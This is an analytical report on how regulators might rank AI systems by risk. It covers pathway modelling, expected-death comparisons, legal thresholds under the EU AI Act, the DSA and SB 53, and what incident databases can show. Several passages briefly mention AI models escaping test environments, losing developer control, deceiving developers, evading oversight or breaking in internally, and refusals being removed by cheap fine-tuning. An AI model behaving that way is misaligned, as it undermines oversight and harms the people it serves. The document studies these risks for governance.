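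Ranking systems by their highest raw score instead of a tier would help only a little. The chatbot scores 1.0 for reach, and the cyber model and the agent both score 1.0 for capability, so the three would still tie for first place.

Adding measures makes the problem worse when any one of them can put a system in the top tier. If each of four independent measures put a fifth of all systems there, 59% of systems would end up in the top tier (1 − 0.8⁴). Errors build up the same way. If each measure wrongly placed 5% of harmless systems in the top tier, about 19% of harmless systems would end up there. Real measures overlap, so both shares would be lower in practice, but a regulator who adds a measure as a precaution should still expect more systems in the top tier.

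Toh and Jain use a system's tier to limit how widely people can access it. A regulator can break some ties by comparing how widely a system is available with what its tier allows. Tier 3 systems shouldn't be available for download, so the open-weight model breaks the rule, while the restricted cyber model and the internal agent may comply. This is a sensible reason to look at the open-weight model first, although the system that breaks an access rule isn't always the most dangerous.

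The highest-tier rule can also miss harm from weak systems. Toh and Jain list no domain that covers emotional dependence, so a companion app used mostly by lonely teenagers could stay in Tier 1, with no record of who uses it, at least until it had a history of incidents.

Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, compares systems without choosing a formula. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Any reasonable formula will rank a model as riskier than another if it is both more capable and less safe, but if it is more capable and safer, the order depends on how much weight the formula gives to capability and safety.

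The same test ranks only one of the ten pairs formed by the five invented systems. The chatbot scores at least as high as the companion app on capability, autonomy and reach, and higher on at least one of them. The order within each of the other nine pairs depends on the formula. For example, averaging the three measures puts the internal agent second, at 0.64, just behind the chatbot's 0.67, while multiplying them puts it fourth.

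### Modelling each pathway

Choosing weights is less arbitrary when they come from an account of how harm happens. Murray and colleagues' method, which multiplies the number of opportunities for harm by the chance and size of the harm, has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. In cybersecurity, different attackers, targets and kinds of attack give 560 combinations, too many to model.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the steps of the attack and the damage.
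3. Estimate each quantity without AI, from past attacks and expert review.
4. Choose test results that indicate what an AI model could contribute.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could pass those tests.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

In the fifth step, Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine that a particular task is the hardest one a model can reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. In the sixth step, a Monte Carlo simulation picks one value from an expert's range for each quantity, multiplies these values together, and repeats this many times to show how uncertain the total is.

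In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each try to lock the files of ten small companies a year. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success costs $500,000, so the annual loss is $10 million. AI then raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the chance of success from 2% to 3%, and the cost of each success by 10%. None of these increases looks alarming alone, but together they raise the annual loss to nearly $24 million, about 2.4 times as much (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1).

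*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine cyberattack scenarios and finds that no single factor was the main reason for the added risk in all of them. The AI available in late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine, most of all for phishing by amateurs. A ranking based only on help with the most sophisticated attacks would have given that scenario little weight.

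In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell, probably in part because of a flaw in the estimates. Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts were used for the rest. The language models often gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, and cutting off the high values lowers the average.

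Both groups worked on ransomware against small companies, where human experts sometimes estimated an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the language models did. If the language models' estimates were too low by the same factor for every scenario, the ranking of scenarios would still be right, but nobody has checked whether they were. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and they model defenders' responses in less detail than they model attackers.

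The work is also slow, since one scenario can take experts up to a month part-time. But once they have linked test results to risk, a ranker can use a new model's test scores to look up its estimated risk, at least until the tests become too easy.

This shortcut's estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so the open-weight model and a restricted model with the same test scores would get the same estimated risk. The ranker has to adjust the number of attackers for each system, which requires information about access that test scores don't include.

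GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies a similar method to biology, using past cases and expert judgement to convert test results into estimates of risk. It considers, for instance, what would follow if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a complex virus by ten percentage points. An evaluator can do this calculation before running the test to find out whether any plausible result would change the ranking.

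Outsiders who want to model pathways have to produce most of the inputs themselves. None of the 12 companies examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it has identified, and only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios. Most monitor two to four kinds of risk, usually without explaining why they chose those.

Modelling pathways takes a lot of work, but it has a big advantage over the other two methods: events can prove its results wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from ransomware and the damage stays flat, modellers have to revise their estimates. By contrast, it is hard to imagine any event that would show that Model X's ECAR should have been 4 × 10²⁵ instead of 6.4 × 10²⁵.

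### Comparing a chatbot with an internal agent

Expected deaths per year are a common unit for comparing the chatbot with the internal agent, although they leave out every harm that doesn't kill anyone. Suppose the chatbot has a billion users and causes one extra death per million users each year, through bad medical advice or by making a crisis worse. It also has a one in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people. Its expected deaths are:

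**10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ × 10⁶ = 1,000 + 10 = 1,010**

The internal agent has no public users, so its everyday harm is close to zero. If p is its annual chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, its expected deaths per year are p × 10⁶. The two systems tie when p is 0.00101, or about 1 in 990.

| Annual chance of disaster (p) | Expected deaths from the agent | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|
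| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Chatbot |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Chatbot |
| 1 in 990 | 1,010 | Tie |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Agent |

The ranker doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below the break-even point. If every credible estimate were below 1 in 10,000, the chatbot would clearly rank first. But for an agent that might get out of its developer's control, credible estimates could fall on both sides of that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as potentially extremely severe and finds that expert opinion on its likelihood varies greatly.

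Experts also disagree about more familiar disasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of how much engineered pandemics might add to the world's annual death rate in a future period of heightened danger. Estimates from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, imply an extra 0.0021% a year, while those from experts in the field imply 0.0385%. In a world of eight billion people, that is about 170,000 and 3.1 million expected deaths a year, respectively. An eighteenfold difference like this could easily move p from one side of 1 in 990 to the other.

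The break-even point depends on guesses. If the chatbot caused one extra death per ten million users, its total would be 110, and the agent would overtake it once p was above about 1 in 9,100. If only the size of the disaster changed, from one million deaths to ten million for both systems, the break-even point would also be about 1 in 9,100. At 100 million deaths, it would be 1 in 50,000.

Evidence from incidents wouldn't resolve this soon. Suppose the agent escapes its test environment twice a year and each escape has the same independent chance of ending in the disaster. At the break-even point, that chance is about 1 in 1,980. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is lower would take about 5,900 escapes without a disaster, or nearly 3,000 years at two escapes a year.

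Evidence about the chatbot would be easier to collect. A thousand extra deaths a year among a billion users are hard to detect, but researchers could study a sample of users in crisis, compare different versions of the model and improve the estimate within months. The chatbot estimate can therefore become fairly precise while the estimate it is compared with remains a guess.

### Why two lists may be better than one

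Because the guess about p can decide the order, it is often better to keep separate lists for widespread and catastrophic harm. Murray and colleagues also recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately, since their method probably underestimates them. Their experts give ranges for the average outcome, and such a range can be narrow even when there is a small chance of something far worse.

The two lists can use different kinds of evidence. Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates where the data support them, scenarios where the margin of error is unacceptably large, and capability alone where even scenarios are impossible. Their example of a harm whose severity is hard to estimate is loss of control, because the possible outcomes vary so much. Numerical estimates mostly suit widespread harm, while many catastrophic pathways will need scenarios or capability tests.

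A rough ranking of the five invented systems by risk of widespread harm can use reach, assuming each user faces a similar risk. A rough ranking by risk of catastrophic harm can use capability multiplied by autonomy.

| Place | One list (all three multiplied) | Widespread harm (reach) | Catastrophic harm (capability × autonomy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass-market chatbot | Mass-market chatbot (1.0) | Internal agent (0.90) |
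| 2 | Open-weight model | Companion app (0.3) | Restricted cyber model (0.80) |
| 3 | Restricted cyber model | Open-weight model (0.2) | Open-weight model (0.48) |
| 4 | Internal agent | Restricted cyber model (0.05) | Mass-market chatbot (0.21) |
| 5 | Companion app | Internal agent (0.02) | Companion app (0.03) |

The internal agent and the companion app take the last two places on the single list, but on separate lists the agent ranks first for catastrophic harm and the app second for widespread harm. Multiplying the measures gave both a low score because each is very high on one measure and low on the other. The app would overtake the chatbot for widespread harm if it were more than about 3.3 times as harmful per user as the chatbot, which is plausible for a product that encourages emotional attachment.

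The rough lists still need adjusting. The open-weight model may belong higher on the catastrophic list, because its developer can't withdraw it or limit who uses it. The agent might belong lower if it is monitored effectively. These judgements are easier to make one pathway at a time than in a formula that also includes the number of users.

Separate lists also make it harder to overlook the chatbot's catastrophic risk, which accounts for only 10 of its 1,010 expected deaths. If the company halved the everyday deaths, the chatbot's combined score would fall to 510, and it would look about half as risky on a single list even though its chance of contributing to a disaster had not changed.

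Concordia AI already keeps separate Risk Indices for cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its report for the third quarter of 2025 found that the Grok models had risen sharply on the loss of control index and Tencent's Hunyuan models on the biological one. All four indices concern catastrophic harm, so a regulator following this approach would have to add a list for everyday harm.

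Separate lists still require the team to weigh everyday deaths against a possible disaster, which is the best objection to them. A team of ten testers has to decide how many people work on each list, and any split implies a view about how the two compare. But the team makes that decision once and in the open. With a single formula, the same decision may depend on a minimum reach of 0.05 that few people outside the team would notice or understand.

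To decide the split, the team also has to consider how much its work would reduce each risk, not only how large each risk is. Suppose a month of testing the chatbot would lead to changes that prevent 10% of its everyday deaths, or 100 a year, while a month spent on the internal agent would halve its chance of causing a disaster. Testing the agent would then be the better use of the month if p were above 1 in 5,000, even though the chatbot remains the larger risk until p reaches 1 in 990.

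## Thresholds in law: users, compute and revenue

A company needs to know whether a law applies to it, preferably before it spends money on a model, so laws turn these measures into fixed cut-offs. So far lawmakers have mainly used three numbers: users, training compute and the developer's revenue. Four invented systems help to show what each number catches:

- A popular assistant took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and has 60 million monthly users in the EU.
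- A restricted cyber model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 50 vetted organisations use it, some of them in the EU.
- An internal agent also took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only its developer's staff in California use it.
- A DNA design model took 5 × 10²² FLOP and has 2,000 users, all of them scientists.

### What lawmakers can count

In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* set out four types of threshold. A law can use a property of the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to develop the model (such as training compute), the model's test results, or the model's impact (such as its number of users).

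It then compares the thresholds by when each number becomes known, which is earliest for compute and latest for user numbers. It also compares whether people agree on how to measure each number and whether outsiders can check it. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few complied.

Compute does well on the first two points, which explains why legislators favor it. The California report still advises against using it alone. Besides the problems with efficient and distilled models, it notes that image, audio and text models need very different amounts of compute, so one threshold can't suit them all. Compute also doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model. The report supports using compute, if at all, only as a quick first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

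Test results and user numbers are closer to the harms that legislators care about, but experts disagree about which tests to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it. The California report therefore recommends no particular number. It recommends that lawmakers let regulators replace the measure as well as the figure, which seems wise given how quickly compute has become a less reliable guide to capability.

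### The AI Act's compute presumption

The EU's AI Act has two routes to its strictest duties for general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

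The developer of such a model must test it, look for ways it could be misused, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

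A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities don't create such a risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This is fairer than a rigid cut-off, since some large models are mediocre. But a company that wants to show its model is weak has little reason to give it good tools or a generous budget during testing.

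The restricted cyber model has 20 times the compute needed to meet the threshold, while the popular assistant has half. The DNA design model isn't covered, because these duties apply only to general-purpose models. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* puts the lower limit for that category at 10²³ FLOP and notes that purely specialist systems, such as weather forecasters, are excluded even if they use more compute.

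Specialist models made from general ones are harder to classify. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a general-purpose developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Digital Magazin cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B. Someone who adapted that model for hacking could use up to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without passing the limit, which is more than the threshold for presuming that a new model poses systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, as the $200 fine-tuning of Llama 2 showed. The original developer keeps its duties but may never hear about the modified version.

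### Can reach alone make a model systemic?

At 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the popular assistant is large enough to count as a general-purpose model, so its developer must already meet the AI Act's basic duties. Arab 48 lists these as technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The stricter duties for systemic risk could apply only if the Commission designated the model. Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission should consider, including a model's size, test results, autonomy, tools and users. Under the annex, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The annex also mentions registered end users but gives no figure for them.

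Ten thousand is far below the millions of users at which Röttger and colleagues thought reach should start to matter, but it counts businesses, which may each serve many people. If each served 500 customers with the model, 10,000 businesses would bring it to 5 million people. Passing 10,000 also satisfies only one item on the list, and the Commission still has to decide whether the model as a whole poses a systemic risk.

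It is disputed whether the European Commission could classify a model as posing systemic risk on reach alone, because the AI Act's wording supports both answers. The definition in Article 3(65), reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 52 Procedure*, describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Reach appears later in the sentence, as one way such a risk can have a significant impact. If this means that a model must have high-impact capabilities, a weak model can't pose a systemic risk however many people use it, since the act judges those capabilities against the most advanced models.

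*Recital 111*, in the act's preamble, supports the opposite reading. It says a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". In its questions and answers on the act, the European Commission also accepts that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach.

Recitals help judges to interpret a law, but they can't override its articles. Recital 111 is also weaker support for the view that reach is enough by itself because it starts from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. *Recital 110* says that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach, but that would be true whether or not reach is enough by itself.

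A better argument for reach comes from Article 51, which is binding. It lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The words "or an impact" would add almost nothing if only highly capable models could qualify. However, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

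If the Commission designated a model based on reach alone, it could probably defend the decision in court, but the developer would have a serious case against it. The Commission's position would be stronger if it could also cite the model's tools or autonomy, which Annex XIII also lists.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is too narrow. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false information should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They also argue that Annex XIII doesn't fix this, because its criteria remain tied to the definition. This is a good objection to the law as policy, but it also suggests that Annex XIII would be hard to use against a popular chatbot whose model is not among the most advanced.

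No designation under Annex XIII appears to have become public, so nobody has tested either reading. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the new powers but does not announce a designated model.

### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its threshold by number of users rather than capability. It puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

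*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold. The Commission designated the discussion site Reddit and the games platform Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT. Mondaq gives 57.2 million users for Reddit and roughly 46.6 million for Roblox. Roblox was less than 4% above the threshold, so a slightly different way of counting users could have put it below.

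From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks from the service, pay for independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. It can be fined up to 6% of global turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage. Data access may be the most useful of these requirements for anyone ranking AI systems by risk, because much of the evidence on harm from ChatGPT currently comes from OpenAI itself.

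The 159.1 million users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, because many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is still unclear whether the DSA's duties extend to the chat function. The designation doesn't separate search from chat, and OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which could include chat. But they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network and not its private messages. If chat is excluded, the DSA will cover ChatGPT's summaries of news sites but perhaps not its conversations with people in distress, where the harm from reach may be much greater.

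The popular assistant has enough users to be designated under the DSA, but the law designates only online platforms and search engines. The DSA probably covers the assistant if it searches the web. If its developer removed the search feature, the assistant could avoid designation even if it kept all 60 million users.

The process is also slow. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2025 that the EU was considering the step, and the duties start about 14 months later. OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT several times since that report. The delay may not matter much for harms that develop slowly, but the surge of sexualised images from Grok was over in days.

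Hacker and colleagues nevertheless think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They cite Grok's images on X as a nearly perfect example of harm from combining a model with a large platform, and the DSA applies to the platform however advanced the model is. They also worry that a compute threshold would overlook small AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure. The DSA would overlook them too. For example, a model that 200 engineers use to run a power grid has too few users to meet the DSA's threshold, and may have been trained with too little compute to meet the AI Act's. However, the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which start to apply in December 2027.

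### Compute and revenue in the United States

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets thresholds for training compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

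Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Training on the 20,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the EU's threshold after about two weeks and California's after nearly five months. Llama 3 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well over the EU's threshold but well under California's.

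New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, the amended act combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with one of $500 million in revenue. In 2025 the California report described proposals in Illinois and New York for annual outside audits, which would address one of SB 53's main weaknesses, its reliance on what companies write about themselves.

SB 53's revenue test is somewhat at odds with the California report, which came out three months before Newsom signed the law. The report warned against ordinary measures of company size because small firms, such as DeepSeek, can build very influential models. But it also accepted that exempting small businesses makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups, and SB 53 uses revenue only to add duties to those triggered by compute.

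The revenue threshold still misses well-funded companies that have no revenue yet. A new laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors and train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP before earning anything. As a frontier developer, it would have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks until its revenue passed $500 million, which might happen a year or two after its model became dangerous. A test that counted spending as well as revenue would close this gap. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the cost of training, with a threshold of $100 million.

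### Models that never leave the company

The laws differ most on internal use, where the AI Act is the hardest to interpret. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also generally defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a company that never offers a model to others can argue it isn't the model's provider.

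However, a model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception covers purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A company that used a very large model to run its own business inside the EU might therefore be subject to the full duties even if the model had no customers. The internal agent is in California, so this argument probably wouldn't apply to it.

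The EU AI Act would not easily have applied to OpenAI's Internal Model 1 either. According to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), it is unclear whether the act covers the Hugging Face break-in, because the act generally exempts testing before release. That wording doesn't quite fit a research model that the company never meant to release. A court could treat such a model as permanent research or decide that the exemption was never meant for it.

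The AI Act gives the Commission some early warning about models that developers intend to sell. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, or after the developer learns that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the notice may arrive during training.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. These developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The internal agent is therefore covered from the start of training, as long as its developer's revenue is above the law's threshold.

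This is the clearest legal recognition so far that a model without customers can be dangerous, but it is limited. The company does the assessment itself, the summary is confidential, and the law defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company might not have to report an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody physically, under either heading.

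The DSA has nothing to say about internal models, as it covers only services that people outside the company use.

The table applies all these tests to the four invented systems. "Yes" means the law puts duties on the developer because of that system. The AI Act columns cover only the stricter duties for models with systemic risk.

| System | AI Act: compute test | AI Act: designation | DSA | California's SB 53 |
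|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular assistant (widely used, weak) | No, half the threshold | Possible, but open to challenge | Yes, if it searches the web | No |
| Restricted cyber model | Yes, once someone in the EU can use it | Not needed | No | Yes, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Internal agent | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes, but duties on internal use only above $500 million in revenue |
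| DNA design model (small specialist) | No | No, it isn't general-purpose | No | No |

The restricted cyber model is the best covered. Having few users doesn't exempt it, because neither compute test depends on the number of users. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* uses Claude Mythos to make the same point. It compares a general-purpose model to a jet engine, which can be dangerous before anyone knows what it will power, and cites Anthropic's vetting of users as the kind of precaution the EU's code of practice suggests.

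None of the legal thresholds covers the DNA design model. Lowering the compute threshold enough to catch it would also bring in many harmless models. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP when The Stack wrote about the guidelines, and the DNA model used less compute than that. A law could instead name a type of model, such as one trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses, and require an inexpensive test of each. This would take more work to draft, but it would match the threshold to the danger.

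### The dispute over the EU's ageing number

The AI Act's threshold dates from 2023, when only a few models were close to 10²⁵ FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

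One argument for raising the threshold is that if dozens of companies owe duties meant for a handful of frontier models, the regulator can give each company less attention, and smaller developers pay for tests that find nothing. Companies also want to know early which rules will apply to them, which is an argument for changing the threshold soon or not at all.

Raising the threshold would leave the duties with the companies that spend the most, while some of the most capable models would escape them. If the threshold had grown fivefold a year for three years, like the largest training runs, it would be 125 times as high, or 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The restricted cyber model, at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would then fall below the threshold. So would any efficient model that does more with less compute, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.5.

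It seems better to keep the 10²⁵ threshold but exempt weak models from the full duties. Article 51 allows this, since it requires the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators, as well as amend the threshold, when necessary. Models above 10²⁵ could undergo a short set of capability tests, and the full duties would apply only to those that did well or that developers meant to give dangerous tools. Compute would then be the first filter, as the California report recommends. The tests would have to cover cyber and biology as well as general ability.

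In February 2026 the Commission ranked a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether that meant dropping them for the year. If the summary is right, the Commission was putting off the work that would make it less dependent on compute.

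In May 2026 the EU adopted amendments to the AI Act that delayed its rules for high-risk systems, but Article 51 still contained the 10²⁵ compute threshold in the official text of 27 July. The Commission turned to enforcement in late August, asking companies about their safety and security measures. Arab 48 reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Being questioned doesn't imply that a company broke the law.

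The scientific panel may matter more than the review, because it can alert the Commission to a dangerous model that the compute figure misses. The panel has 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that they first met in person on 23 November. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has about 40 people in its safety unit, according to Uuk's summary. With so few staff, the office would struggle to test dozens of models thoroughly, even if the threshold picked out the right ones.

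## Checking a ranking and keeping it current

Regulators with few staff need a way to find errors in a ranking that takes less work than constant retesting. One option is to compare the ranking with later incidents.

To test a ranking fairly, the ranker should fix it on a set date, write down how many incidents to expect from each system, and count only later incidents. Suppose the ranker expects 10 reported incidents from a chatbot in a year. If 14 are reported, the estimate may still be right, since chance alone would produce 14 or more about 14% of the time. If 30 are reported, either the estimate was too low or people have started reporting a larger share of incidents, and public incident records make it hard to tell which.

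### How incident databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles. Human editors then decide which articles describe a harm or near miss involving an AI system. Under the database's editorial guide, a later article about the same event usually counts as another report, not a new incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the database's submissions.

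The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor called AIM. AIM draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models sort the stories into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked, but many entries overlap, because articles about the same event can become separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. The researchers found 77 entries for 2025 about American chatbot users and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

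Both databases depend on press attention. Someone has to notice a harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half the remaining cases dropped out at each of these six stages, fewer than 2% would reach the database. A shocking answer from an American chatbot has a good chance of getting through, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country has very little chance.

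The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of its importance. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific volunteer often submits many of the articles about an incident. One such volunteer said they stopped submitting articles when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

Incident counts also rise with user numbers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the American financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. A table in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) has Tesla, Facebook and Google at the top. More users produce more incidents even if the rate of harm is the same, and journalists prefer to write about products their readers know. Reach therefore partly determines incident counts, so a ranking by reach will seem to pass a test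 against them. Unreleased models will seem harmless until someone discloses an incident, as happened with the break-ins of 2026.

Trends in the counts are hard to interpret too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public interest in AI increases reporting, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Companies' own counts of banned accounts depend partly on how hard they look for misuse, so a careful company can appear to have the worst users.

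Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked the AIID against better data from California, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The state's monthly figures reached 22, while the AIID never had more than four incidents in a month. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The comparison is slightly unfair because the state's figures include minor collisions that few newspapers would cover. But it is good evidence that the database can't show whether self-driving cars are becoming more or less dangerous from month to month.

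### Turning counts into rates

A ranker can correct for user numbers by dividing incidents by exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. Mengesha and colleagues did this for conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%.

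Those shares are probably much too high. The researchers took them from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations and applied them to ordinary use and to other companies' chatbots. The direction of the change is more believable than the levels, because much of the error is the same in both years. But the researchers calculate only a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

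The next table compares three invented systems over one year.

| System | Users | Reported incidents | Incidents per million users | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbot | 1 billion | 200 | 0.2 | 0.17–0.23 |
| Specialist assistant | 5,000 | 4 | 800 | 220–2,050 |
| Restricted model | 400 | 0 | 0 | Up to 7,500 |

The chatbot has 50 times as many incidents as the specialist assistant, but the assistant's rate is 4,000 times as high. The assistant's rate is based on only four incidents, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 220 to 2,050 per million. Even the bottom of that range is about 1,000 times the chatbot's rate. The assistant therefore looks far more dangerous to each user, but the chatbot causes more incidents in total and may belong higher in a ranking of widespread harm.

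Uneven reporting could reverse this result. If the assistant's users are professionals who must report every fault, while chatbot users report one in 10,000, the chatbot's true rate is higher. A gap that large is possible. For 2024, the AIID contained two cases that matched Mengesha and colleagues' question about self-harm, while they estimated 2.4 million bad responses.

The ranker also has to consider why the assistant was singled out. Suppose 1,000 small systems each have 5,000 users and a true rate of 200 incidents per million users a year, or one expected incident a year per system. About 19 of them would have four or more incidents in a year by chance alone. Four incidents are a good reason to investigate the assistant, but if the ranker picked it out because of them, the ranker should expect its observed rate to be lower next year.

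### What a year without incidents can prove

The restricted model's record looks reassuring, but 400 users are too few to prove much. Suppose each user has the same independent chance, r, of being involved in an incident during the year. The chance that all 400 avoid one is (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

**(1 − r)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 ÷ 400 = 0.75%**

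Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. In this example, a rate of 0.75% would produce three incidents in an average year, and none in about one year out of 20.

The upper limit of 0.75%, or 7,500 per million, is far above the specialist assistant's 800. The ranker therefore can't put the restricted model below the assistant just because it has had no incidents. Lowering the limit to 800 per million would take a year without an incident among 3,750 users. The rule also assumes somebody notices and reports every incident. If people report only one in ten, the limit rises to 7.5%.

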